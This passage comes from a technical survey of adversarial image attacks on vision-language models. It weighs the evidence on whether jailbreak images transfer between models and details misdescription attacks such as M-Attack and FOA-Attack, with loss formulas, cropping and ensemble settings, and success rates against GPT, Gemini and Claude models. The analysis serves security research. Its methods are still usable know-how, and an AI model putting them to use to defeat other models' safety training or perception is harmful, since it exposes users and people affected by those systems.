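The best results come from a modified model. When Rando and colleagues optimised a separate image for each request and kept the shortcut in place during testing, both the embedding and one-hot versions succeeded about 70 per cent of the time. When they removed the shortcut, so that the same Chameleon model processed the images normally, success fell to 0 per cent for the embedding version and 47.5 per cent for the one-hot version.

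None of the images transferred. On Chameleon-30B, a larger model of the same family, the rate of unsafe answers was 0 per cent with and without them. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a separate encoder and projector, the rate rose from 8.8 to 10 per cent, or one more unsafe answer across 80 requests. Rando and colleagues also tried the images they had optimised for single requests, and those did not transfer either.

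The images from the embedding shortcut add little to the evidence because they did poorly on the normal Chameleon-7B. Those from the one-hot shortcut are more informative, since images made that way worked on that model almost half the time. However, Chameleon-30B is a poor test of transfer. It refused 98.8 per cent of the requests, and Rando and colleagues note that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too. Even the researchers' GCG text attacks succeeded at most 6.3 per cent of the time on Chameleon-30B.

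LLaVA-1.6 was easier to influence. The best text attack from Chameleon-7B raised its rate of unsafe answers to 41.3 per cent, but the results were erratic, and a version optimised on more requests produced a rate of 7.5 per cent, slightly below the rate with no attack. LLaVA-1.6 was therefore vulnerable to transferred text jailbreaks, but the image jailbreaks still failed to transfer to it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) later found that text jailbreaks can also transfer between Prismatic models, which suggests that these VLMs are not resistant to transferred attacks in general.

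Rando and colleagues also report that their success rates varied drastically with the attack's settings. Changing the parameter that controls how evenly the one-hot shortcut spreads its probabilities raised success on the surrogate from 12.9 to 71.3 per cent. They did not tune the attack comparably for transfer, and they tested only one pair of early-fusion models. Their result makes it unlikely that the projector is the only obstacle to transfer, but it doesn't show that early-fusion models are safe from transferred images.

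### Commercial assistants and embedding attacks

Schaeffer and colleagues say they made serious efforts to find transferable attacks on VLMs and largely failed, but they do not claim that none exist. They also say that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, and that optimising the images differently might have changed the findings significantly. In describing their attack, they mention neither random cropping nor a search for flat regions of the loss, which other attacks use to improve transfer. Later studies report jailbreak images that do transfer, including *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which agrees that the earlier images were highly specific to the models they came from.

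The 2024 search tested its images only on open models with at most 13 billion parameters, not on commercial assistants. The paper mentions GPT-4V, Claude 3 and Gemini to explain why transfer would be dangerous. Images computed on open VLMs hardly ever worked on other open VLMs with the same parts, so it would be surprising if they had worked on larger systems with more safety training. That is an extrapolation, though, and the GCG attack shows that a jailbreak can transfer from small open models to commercial ones.

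They also did not try an attack that matches embeddings, so their experiments leave unclear whether the images failed to transfer because jailbreaking is a difficult aim or because the surrogates were whole VLMs. Testing a targeted misdescription attack computed on the same Prismatic models would have helped to separate these explanations. If it had transferred between models where the jailbreak images did not, the difficulty of the aim would be the likelier cause. If it had also failed, the use of whole VLMs as surrogates would be more suspect.

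## Later reports of jailbreak images that do transfer

The images from the 2024 search almost never jailbroke a model other than those they were computed on. Since then, researchers have reported transferred images that succeed on 30 to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. These rates should be compared with the rates without an attack, because many VLMs answer some harmful requests anyway. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reports that the open model LLaVA-1.6 answered 80 per cent of one set of requests with no attack and 88 per cent with a transferred image.

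A test also needs controls beyond the bare request, because attackers often reword it. The test should send the new wording without an image, and then with an ordinary image, since any picture may change how a model responds. If the ordinary image works as well as the optimised one, the attack has not transferred. The judge should look for usable help, not just toxic wording. It also matters how closely the victim is related to the surrogate, and whether the image contains legible words, since a model that follows a written instruction in an image is following an ordinary prompt. None of the studies below reports all of these controls.

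### UltraBreak

UltraBreak, the method introduced in that paper, uses a single surrogate model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, to compute one image for all requests. Its developers attribute earlier failures to transfer to the usual loss, which is designed to make the surrogate produce a prepared response word for word. They found that this loss changes abruptly as the pixels change, so the optimisation settles on an image that suits only one model. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) reports similar fragility on LLaVA-1.5, where changing the model's parameters by as little as 0.0002 could stop a jailbreak image from working.

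UltraBreak changes the objective and constrains the image. Its new loss compares meanings, so it also rewards words close in meaning to those in the prepared response. The optimiser randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image, which must still work after these changes, and a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels keeps it smooth. On AdvBench, one of the request sets from the 2024 search, average success on four victims was 30 per cent with the new loss alone, 40 per cent with the constraints alone and 58 per cent with both. The constraints therefore matter at least as much as the loss, which fits the suggestion by Schaeffer and colleagues that transfer may require a more tightly constrained optimisation.

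The attack also changes the text, adding a request for steps and an instruction to begin the reply with a set phrase. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that each victim model answered harmfully. The developers optimised the "unconstrained image" with the new loss but without the constraints.

| Victim model | No attack | Reworded text, no image | Unconstrained image | UltraBreak image |
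|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 1.9 | 10.4 | 27.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.4 | 30.0 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.4 | – | – | 30.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 |

On LLaVA-1.6, the attack appears to raise the rate by more than 70 points, but the image contributes less than two of them, and the text accounts for the rest. Three different opening phrases gave similar results on GLM-4.1V, and the developers argue from this that the attack doesn't depend on the prompt. But all three prompts ordered the model to begin with some phrase, so the test shows only that the choice of phrase is unimportant.

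On the other models, the image clearly matters. UltraBreak's developers report no test with an ordinary image, but the unconstrained image is a reasonable substitute. It comes with the same text, and they describe it as failing to transfer. UltraBreak beats it by 44 points on Qwen-VL, 33 on Qwen2.5-VL and 21 on GLM-4.1V. The two Qwen targets come from the same company as the surrogate but were trained separately. GLM-4.1V and Kimi-VL belong to unrelated families, so some of the effect carries over between families.

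Results on SafeBench, a second set of requests, show why the substitute is needed. GLM-4.1V answered 8 per cent of these requests with the reworded text alone, 48 per cent with the unconstrained image and 66 per cent with UltraBreak's. An image made with Qi and colleagues' older method reached 68 per cent on the same model. That image had worked on less than 1 per cent of requests on its own surrogate, so its success on GLM-4.1V is hard to attribute to transfer. GLM-4.1V's answers to these requests evidently depend on much besides the optimised pattern.

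Toxic wording doesn't explain UltraBreak's results, because the judge model checked whether each reply fulfilled the request. A second evaluator scored replies from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were. On AdvBench, the average of these scores rose from 0.02 to 0.55 for Qwen-VL and from 0.02 to 0.19 for GLM-4.1V.

Legible words are harder to rule out. When the developers added the random transformations, shapes resembling text appeared in the image, and the smoothness penalty made them more coherent. The developers suggest that many VLMs respond to such shapes because their training includes reading text in images. If so, UltraBreak works partly by changing what the model appears to recognise in the image, which makes it less like the 2024 attack and more like a misdescription attack. Writing on an image can be effective. FigStep, which puts the harmful request into the picture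 as text and needs no gradients, averaged 67 per cent on the SafeBench victims, against 71 per cent for UltraBreak, though it needs a new image for every request. Asking the victim models to transcribe UltraBreak's image would be a simple way to test whether they recognise any text in it.

### UltraBreak on commercial models

The main commercial test used small, inexpensive models and left out the most harmful requests. UltraBreak raised the rate of harmful answers from 26 to 39 per cent on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28 to 42 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6 to 16 per cent on Claude 3 Haiku. The percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model, which would make each gain five to seven extra harmful answers. That is too few to rule out chance for any one model, though the rate rose on all three. There is no figure for the reworded text alone, so some of the gain may come from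 the wording.

The effect disappeared on larger models. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 24 per cent of requests without the attack and 26 per cent with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30 to 20 per cent. The attack's developers attribute this to the difference in size between surrogate and victim. In their tests within the Qwen family, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and weakened with a larger victim. But commercial models also differ from a 7-billion-parameter open model in their safety training and filters, and these tests can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of size.

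### A hundred images per request

Lin and colleagues tried to make jailbreak images rely less on the surrogate's early layers and on fine image detail. They computed 100 images for each request on LLaVA-1.5 and counted a success if any of them worked. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 44 per cent of AdvBench requests against LLaVA-1.6. However, UltraBreak's developers, using the same benchmark and judge model, found that LLaVA-1.6 answered 21 per cent of the requests with no attack, and 100 attempts at each request would probably have raised that figure too.

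Even with 100 images, success rates across three sets of requests were only 1 to 3 per cent on GPT-5, 1 to 5 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4 and 6 to 19 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lin and colleagues also tried a single image per request on one set, where the rates were 2, 0 and 3 per cent respectively. They report an average relative improvement of 70 per cent over a standard attack on these commercial models, but in several of the cases behind that average, the success rate rose only from 1 to 2 per cent.

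### Jailbreak Connectivity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the highest success rates on recent commercial models in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, based on experiments run in September and October 2026. They start with two images that jailbreak the surrogate, Qwen3-VL-8B, and look for a curved path between them along which every image also jailbreaks it. In one example, all 21 images sampled from the curve succeeded on the surrogate, compared with 12 of 21 from a straight blend of the two endpoints.

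To find images that also work on a particular victim model, Zhang and colleagues train two small classifiers built on CLIP ViT-B/32. One predicts whether the victim will respond to an image, and the other predicts whether the response will be harmful. Both learn from the victim's recorded replies to earlier images, so an attacker must first query the victim or obtain such records. The attack therefore combines transfer with feedback. The feedback is important, since removing either classifier lowered the success rate. On InternVL3.5 it fell from 70 per cent to 55 or 39 per cent, depending on which classifier was removed, and on Gemma 3 it fell from 79 per cent to about 55 per cent. Zhang and colleagues did not report a version with both removed, so we can't tell how often the attack would succeed through transfer alone.

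With this guidance, the images reached 42 per cent on GPT-5.6 and 47 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17 and 20 per cent for FigStep. Zhang and colleagues give no rates for these two models without an attack. The open models answered only about 5 per cent of plain text requests, which suggests that the baseline is low here too. FigStep's scores can't be used as the baseline, because an attack can make a model more cautious, as UltraBreak apparently did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

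The choice of requests doesn't seem to have inflated the averages. The benchmark includes legal, financial and health advice, topics that UltraBreak's developers dropped from SafeBench because it is debatable whether answering is harmful. Without them, the averages would be almost the same, at 40 and 47 per cent.

More puzzlingly, the images worked better on Gemma 3, at 79 per cent, than on the surrogate, at 75 per cent. For requests about government decisions, the rates were 84 and 36 per cent. The classifiers may explain part of this, but the FORCE method, which Zhang and colleagues tested without them, also did slightly better on Gemma 3 than on the surrogate. Gemma 3 may be more likely to answer when a request comes with a picture. Sending it the same requests with the unaltered starting images would test that.

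Zhang and colleagues also made a universal image, which worked for 34 of 40 new requests on Qwen3-VL and 22 of 40 on InternVL3.5. They don't report trying it on the commercial models.

### Images that make models more toxic

*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) uses a zeroth-order attack, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, as Zhao and colleagues did. The attack is limited to 50,000 evaluations. It requires the probability the model gives to chosen harmful sentences, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show, whereas Zhao and colleagues needed only the model's answers.

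Guan and colleagues then moved the images between three open models and counted toxic continuations with the same test Qi and colleagues used in 2023. The table shows the best result for each pair across four perturbation budgets, as a percentage of continuations.

| Image computed on | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.1 | 64.2 | 61.5 |
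| InstructBLIP | 46.7 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| LLaVA | 47.8 | 63.1 | 61.4 |

MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both use Vicuna, so transfer between them is less surprising than transfer to LLaVA, which uses a different language model with more safety training. Yet the largest increase is on LLaVA, and it barely depends on which image is used. LLaVA's rate stays between 60 and 62 per cent for every surrogate and every budget, including images computed on LLaVA itself. If the optimised pattern caused the increase, an image made for LLaVA should work better than one made for another model, and a larger budget should help.

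The jump may therefore come from something common to all these runs. The rates without an attack match those Qi and colleagues published in 2023. If Guan and colleagues reused them, a difference in set-up between the two studies could account for much of the jump. Running an unoptimised image with the same settings would test this. On MiniGPT-4, images from LLaVA with no limit on the changes gave a rate of 35.8 per cent, almost the same as with no attack.

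These results provide little evidence about whether jailbreaks transfer, because Guan and colleagues measured only toxic language in their transfer tests. They did test compliance with harmful instructions, with success rates of 60 to 83 per cent in a manual evaluation, but only on the models they had optimised the images for.

### How far the 2024 finding still holds

UltraBreak is the strongest counterexample to the 2024 result, but it also partly reproduces it. Its unconstrained image jailbroke the surrogate on 63 per cent of AdvBench requests but Qwen2.5-VL on only 2 per cent. Constraining the image and changing the loss raised the Qwen2.5-VL figure to 36 per cent, still with only one surrogate. So jailbreak images can transfer between open VLMs, and the earlier failures were at least partly due to how researchers optimised the images.

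The choice of surrogate may have contributed too. UltraBreak transferred less well when its developers computed the image on LLaVA-1.6, and they attribute this to that model's weak safety training. An image doesn't have to do much to jailbreak a model that already complies with most requests. The Prismatic models used in 2024 also lacked safety training and may have been poor surrogates for the same reason. UltraBreak was not tested against any Prismatic models, so this is a guess.

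The 2024 finding has held up better for leading commercial models. A single image computed without feedback from the victim had little or no measurable effect on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are much higher, but they come from attacks that learned from the victim's replies. They would be stronger evidence of transfer if Zhang and colleagues had also tested the unaltered images and the path without its classifiers.

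## M-Attack: a few CLIP encoders against GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude

Without feedback from the victim model, jailbreak images have had little effect on leading commercial models, but images that change what a model reports seeing have done much better. M-Attack (Li et al., 2025) makes such images with three public CLIP encoders, without a language model or any queries to the victim. In 95 of 100 trials, GPT-4o's description of the altered image resembled its description of the target image. The researchers only asked the models to describe pictures, so the trials don't show whether such an image could make a model comply with a harmful request.

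### The objective

AttackVLM, the method from 2023, compares the whole altered image with the whole target image. M-Attack compares pieces of them. At each step it cuts a random rectangle out of the altered image and another out of the target image, resizes both to the encoder's full input size, and changes the pixels so that the two embeddings move closer together. The attacker maximises

(1/m) Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(Tₛ(x′)), fⱼ(Tₜ(y)) ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

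Here x is the source image, x′ its altered version and y the target image. Tₛ and Tₜ are the random crops, and the attack draws new ones at every step. The encoders are f₁ to fₘ, with m = 3, and averaging over them favours changes that raise the similarity on all three. Li and colleagues used ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-g/14, a much larger CLIP encoder with 14-pixel patches. They expected the encoders with small patches to contribute fine detail and ViT-B/32 to contribute overall structure.

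Each crop covers 50 to 100 per cent of the image's area, and the gradient affects only the pixels inside it, so the finished image combines many partial edits. If the crops were square, the smallest would be 71 per cent as wide as the image, and every crop would include a central region 41 per cent as wide as the image. Pixels near the corners would fall inside far fewer crops. Li and colleagues say the centre accumulates content the crops share, while the margins collect more varied detail.

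M-Attack updates the image with ordinary signed-gradient steps of size 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. Li and colleagues also tried two other optimisers, with broadly similar results. With a budget of 16, M-Attack's finished images differ from the originals by about 8 levels per colour value on average, compared with about 15 for SSA-CWA, the method used against Bard. Larger changes therefore don't explain M-Attack's success.

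Little of this is new on its own, and the important addition is the cropping. Li and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract of the conference version that others had already matched source images to target images in a simple way.

### Results on commercial models

For the main test, Li and colleagues took 100 images from the dataset of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, resized them to 224 by 224 pixels and optimised each for 300 steps. A language model compared the victim model's descriptions of the altered image and the target image, and rated their similarity from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as a success, a fairly lenient criterion. The table gives success rates in per cent. AnyAttack, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, generates the changes with a network trained on a large image collection.

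| Budget | Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | M-Attack | 95 | 78 | 29 |
| 16 | AnyAttack | 42 | 48 | 23 |
| 8 | M-Attack | 82 | 46 | 5 |
| 8 | AnyAttack | 13 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | M-Attack | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | AnyAttack | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The judge seems to have produced few false positives. AttackVLM's images never scored above 2 per cent, even though their changes were slightly larger on average.

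Halving the budget to 8 only slightly reduced M-Attack's success on GPT-4o but removed nearly all of it on Claude, where M-Attack did no better than AnyAttack. The 29 per cent on Claude came partly from tuning. Li and colleagues used a step size of 0.75 for that model because it had worked best there, while the standard step size of 1 gave 26 per cent.

When Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 images, the rates fell to 87 per cent on GPT-4o, 76 on Gemini and 19 on Claude. If the true rate on GPT-4o were 87 per cent, a random sample of 100 would produce 95 or more successes less than one time in a hundred, so the smaller set was probably a little easier, unless the tests differed in some other way. A largely separate team, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), reran M-Attack on 1,000 images for *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* and obtained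 87, 76 and 18 per cent by the same criterion. These figures are a better estimate of the attack's strength than the more widely quoted 95 per cent, and GPT-4o and Gemini are still highly vulnerable at these rates.

The descriptions usually captured only part of the target image. Li and colleagues labelled each target by hand with keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked which appeared in the victim model's description. GPT-4o mentioned at least one keyword in 82 per cent of cases and all in 13 per cent.

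Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were no harder to fool. M-Attack succeeded on 94 per cent of images with OpenAI's o1 and 81 per cent with the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0. With Claude 3.7, it succeeded on 35 per cent with extended reasoning and 37 per cent without it. Li and colleagues suggest that the models reason only in text, and that their vision components are similar to those of the ordinary versions. Reasoning that starts from a misread image can't easily correct the misreading. M-Attack still works on much newer models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured success rates of 40 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 85 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

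### A closer match on the surrogates, a weaker attack

In the most informative experiment, Li and colleagues cropped both images, only the altered one, only the target, or neither. Without cropping, similarity to the target was highest on the surrogate encoders, but the success rate was lowest on the commercial models. Leaving the target uncropped made little difference, so the benefit comes from cropping the altered image.

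So an attacker can't judge an image by how well it does on the surrogates. Among these methods, the one with the highest surrogate similarity is the worst. AttackVLM's text matching showed the same pattern in 2023, probably also because the extra similarity came from peculiarities of the surrogate.

Jia and colleagues' results complicate the comparison with AttackVLM, however. Using ViT-g/14 alone as the surrogate, they report a 70 per cent success rate for AttackVLM on GPT-4o at the 0.3 threshold. Li and colleagues reported 2 per cent for the same method and encoder, and the gap is too large to be chance. Jia and colleagues' version of AttackVLM may have included M-Attack's random crops, in which case the 70 per cent would show how much cropping achieves with a single encoder. If their version compared whole images, whole-image matching transfers far better than Li and colleagues found.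 The keyword scores don't show which explanation is right. For AttackVLM with this encoder, Jia and colleagues' scores are identical to Li and colleagues', including a 7 per cent rate of matching any keyword on GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with a 70 per cent success rate.

#### Why cropping might help

Li and colleagues argue that cropping puts recognisable details of the target into the altered image, and that commercial models respond to these details regardless of their training. They also tested other random transformations and found that rotating or shifting the image worked reasonably well, but varying its colours worked much worse.

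These results also fit a more mechanical explanation. Cropping, shifting or rotating the picture changes which pixels fall into each square of the encoder's patch grid, so a pattern that depends on exact patch borders would stop working. Such a pattern would probably also fail on a victim model that resizes the image or uses a different patch size. Changing the colours doesn't move the picture relative to the grid, so it doesn't rule out these patterns. The two explanations are compatible, since a recognisable picture of a bus is also a pattern that still works after a small shift.

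Crop size also affects success. With crops covering 10 to 40 per cent of the image, the success rate was 57 per cent on GPT-4o, 63 per cent on Gemini and zero on Claude. Crops of that size often don't overlap, so different parts of the image can take on unrelated content. With crops covering 10 to 90 per cent, the rates rose to 90, 81 and 12 per cent. Crops that each cover more than half the image always overlap, which forces successive edits to be consistent with each other.

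Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that pieces of two images can match more closely than the images' overall embeddings do, because each piece can pair with its best counterpart. They conclude that matching pieces should produce stronger adversarial images. Their own experiment gives a reason to doubt that a closer match makes a stronger attack, because the method that came closest to the target on the surrogates, at least by whole-image similarity, transferred worst.

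#### How nearly unrelated steps add up

Zhao, Li and colleagues, whose team overlaps with M-Attack's, later compared the attack's gradients from successive steps in the region where the crops overlapped and found that their cosine similarity was almost zero. Even with the target crop held fixed, it was below 0.1 when the crops of the altered image shared 60 per cent of their area. They attribute this to the patch grid, since a small shift changes the contents of every patch and then how the patches influence one another. The gradients of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, stayed consistent under the same test.

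It may seem surprising that an attack could work at all if each step ignores the one before. Zhao, Li and colleagues model each gradient as

g = μ + ξ,

where μ is a direction that all crops share and ξ is a part specific to the current crop. Suppose that ξ is six times as long as μ and points in an unrelated direction each time. Two gradients then have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 36) ≈ 0.03, which would look like zero on a graph. Over 300 steps, though, the shared parts add up to 300 times the length of μ, while the crop-specific parts mostly cancel and reach only about 6 × √300 ≈ 104 times that length. The shared direction ends up dominating by nearly three to one. M-Attack keeps only the signs of the gradients and clips the result, so this is a rough picture, but it shows how hundreds of apparently unrelated steps can build one coherent pattern.

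Their improved attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops before each step. In the example above, that would raise the similarity between steps to about 0.22. They measured about 0.2, although M-Attack-V2 also handles the target image differently and reuses earlier gradients. It did better after 100 steps than M-Attack did after 500.

#### What the three encoders contribute

Using several encoders matters about as much as the cropping. When Li and colleagues removed the ensemble, performance fell by about 40 per cent, and combining it with cropping helped more than the sum of their separate benefits. The encoders that matter most also differ between target models. Leaving out only ViT-B/32 cut the success rate against Claude from 26 to 3 per cent but barely affected GPT-4o.

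The two techniques plausibly reinforce each other. Cropping removes patterns that depend on the exact position of the patch grid, and the ensemble removes patterns that only one encoder responds to. A pattern that remains after both is more likely to affect a model the attacker has never examined.

### FOA-Attack

Jia and colleagues developed FOA-Attack, which keeps M-Attack's random crops and three encoders but changes what the attacker matches. M-Attack compares one embedding per crop. Many VLMs use the patch vectors instead, so an attack that matches only that embedding may leave much of the information these models use unchanged.

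FOA-Attack therefore also compares patch vectors. There are too many of them to match one by one, and many are nearly redundant, so it sorts each image's patch vectors into a few clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. For one encoder, the loss that the attacker minimises is

1 − cos(X, Y) + 0.2 Σₐ Σ_b Cₐb πₐb.

X and Y are the embeddings of the altered image and the target image. Cₐb is the cost of matching cluster a of the altered image with cluster b of the target, and is low when their centres are similar. The weight πₐb is the share of cluster a that goes to cluster b. Choosing these weights to minimise the total cost is an optimal transport problem, originally the problem of moving goods from suppliers to customers as cheaply as possible. FOA-Attack solves it approximately with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the weights until the shares balance.

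The balance matters because it requires every cluster in both images to be matched in full. Suppose the target image has three clusters, corresponding to a bus, a road and a blue sky. If each cluster in the altered image could match whichever target cluster was easiest, they might all end up matching the sky. The transport constraint requires some part of the altered image to match the bus.

FOA-Attack also adjusts the weight of each encoder during optimisation. It divides the encoder's current loss by its loss at the previous step and gives more weight to encoders whose loss is falling slowly. The adjustment is usually small. If the loss fell by 5 per cent on one encoder and 1 per cent on the other two, the first encoder's weight would be about 0.97 and the other two would each be about 1.01.

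Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images, with 300 steps and a budget of 16. They required a similarity score above 0.5, so M-Attack's rates in the next table are lower than those given earlier. All figures are percentages.

| Victim model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
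| Claude 3.7 | 8.9 | 15.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 68.3 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 52.6 | 70.7 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | 21.3 | 35.3 |

FOA-Attack did better on every model. Gemma 3 was much harder to fool than GPT-4o, even though anybody can download it and it is probably far smaller.

Part of FOA-Attack's improvement over M-Attack comes from a retry. FOA-Attack starts with three clusters and, if the image fails, tries again with five. In a test on 100 images against GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded on 73 per cent. FOA-Attack succeeded on 76 per cent at the first attempt and 81 per cent after the retry, so the retry accounts for five of the eight points. M-Attack uses random crops, so a second run would produce a different image that might also succeed where the first had failed, but Jia and colleagues report no such run. The attacker also has to know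 that the first image failed. The obvious way to find out is to show it to the victim model, which departs slightly from an attack that relies on transfer alone.

The retry also roughly doubled the computing time, from 113 to 217 minutes for the 100 images. M-Attack took 90 minutes on the same hardware, or less than a minute per image, so either is fast enough for a determined attacker.

Jia and colleagues also tested FOA-Attack with one component removed at a time. Success on GPT-4o fell from 81 to 76 per cent without the patch clusters, to 78 per cent without the whole-image term, and to 79 per cent without the adjustable weights. Removing the clusters also caused the largest drop on Claude 3.5, from 16 to 12 per cent. These differences are two to five images out of 100, too few to rank the components with confidence. Along with the small gain on the first attempt, they suggest that patch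 matching helps but that most of FOA-Attack's success comes from what it takes from M-Attack.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, a follow-up from October 2026, keeps the clusters but uses "unbalanced" transport, which relaxes the rule that every cluster must be matched in full. Applied strictly, that rule can force poor matches when the two images have little in common. The method also varies the image's appearance during optimisation so that the adversarial changes depend less on the particular surrogates. In the paper's reported results, it outperforms earlier attacks on both open and commercial models.

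### What a successful attack achieves

A successful attack of this kind makes the model describe an image wrongly but not break any of its rules, so the attacker doesn't have to overcome safety training. M-Attack's 95 per cent success rate therefore can't be compared directly with the near-zero transfer rates of jailbreak images.

A wrong description can still do harm if a person or another system acts on it. *ADVEDM* (2025) considers VLMs that control embodied agents such as robots, which need to know what objects are in front of them. Its two attacks target particular objects, which requires finer control than replacing the description of a whole scene. To test transfer, the researchers optimised 100 everyday photographs on three CLIP encoders and one SigLIP encoder, using SSA-CWA and a budget of 16, and gave the results to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Success fell by roughly 20 per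 cent for one attack and 30 per cent for the other, compared with tests in which the attacker knew part of the victim model. The test used still photographs and general-purpose assistants, so it shows that the models can misperceive a chosen object, but not what a robot would then do.

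## How success is scored, and what the same attacks score on successive models

Researchers can check a classifier's label against the correct one, but an assistant answers in sentences, so someone has to decide whether "a red vehicle in heavy traffic" counts as describing a target image of a bus. Success rates depend heavily on that decision, and papers often quote them without saying how it was made.

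### Similarity scores and thresholds

Most studies since M-Attack have kept its scoring method. The victim model describes both the altered image and the target image, and a second language model (the judge) rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold. Having the victim describe the target too is sensible, because it removes differences of style between models and doesn't penalise the attack for details the victim would have missed anyway.

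Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) print the judge's full instructions in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. Descriptions that share a subject and a core meaning score 0.7 or above. Those that share a subject but differ in perspective or lack details score from 0.5 to 0.7. Those that share a general theme but are "not highly similar" score from 0.3 to 0.5, and unrelated descriptions score up to 0.2. On this scale, the 0.3 threshold that Li and colleagues used for M-Attack counts replies that share only a theme with the target as successes, while the 0.5 threshold that Jia and colleagues used requires the same subject.

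The judge is also instructed not to lower the score for extra information in a description unless it contradicts the other description. The comparison does not include the source image. A reply that mentions both the original dog and the bus could therefore count as a success, although a person reading it might notice that something was wrong.

In Li and colleagues' test of M-Attack on 1,000 images, the success rate depended heavily on the threshold. The same GPT-4o replies gave a rate of 87 per cent at a threshold of 0.3, 61 per cent at 0.5, 23 per cent at 0.8 and 6 per cent at 0.9. Wang, Ma and colleagues reran M-Attack and got nearly the same rates at the two highest thresholds, 22 and 6 per cent. The table gives more of their results, in per cent, including those for their own method, PRAF-Attack.

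| Attack and victim | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-4o | 68.1 | 47.8 | 38.3 | 22.4 | 6.4 |
| M-Attack on GPT-5.4 | 23.0 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| PRAF-Attack on GPT-4o | 92.5 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 20.6 |
| PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 40.8 | 31.8 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| PRAF-Attack on Claude 4.7 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 30.7 | 9.5 |

PRAF-Attack has the highest success rate at every threshold, but the size of its lead depends on the threshold. On GPT-4o it succeeds about 1.4 times as often as M-Attack at 0.5 and more than three times as often at 0.9. The 0.9 threshold probably understates both attacks. A model that describes the same picture twice will not always produce two descriptions that a judge rates above 0.9, so even a perfect attack might succeed well under 100 per cent of the time. Scoring pairs of descriptions of the same unaltered image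 would show the highest success rate an attack could reach.

A single threshold also hides partial success. M-Attack's images reached 0.5 on GPT-5.4 23 per cent of the time, but their average score was 0.26. From the rates in the table, the successful images can account for at most 0.16 of that average, so the failures must have averaged about 0.13. Chain of Attack, an older method that never succeeded on this model, averaged 0.02 overall. Many of M-Attack's failed images had evidently moved the description part of the way towards the target.

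How well does the judge agree with people? Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, had three annotators look at 300 replies from GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without seeing the judge's verdicts. By majority vote, the annotators counted 77.7 per cent as successes, and the judge, with a threshold of 0.3, counted 79.3 per cent. The two agreed on 93.7 per cent of the replies. Some agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

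κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa between the two raters was 0.81 overall but only 0.64 on GPT-5. Both raters counted more than 90 per cent of GPT-5's replies as successes, so they would agree 86 per cent of the time by chance, and even a few disagreements would lower kappa substantially.

This is the best evidence that a threshold of 0.3 isn't far too lenient. However, it comes from a single attack, and the annotators judged whether a reply matched the target's meaning, which is itself a fairly loose criterion. For the version of the same team's attack that queries the victim model, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 cut the success rate from 97 to 69 per cent on GPT-5 and from 70 to 31 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

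### Keywords and yes-or-no questions

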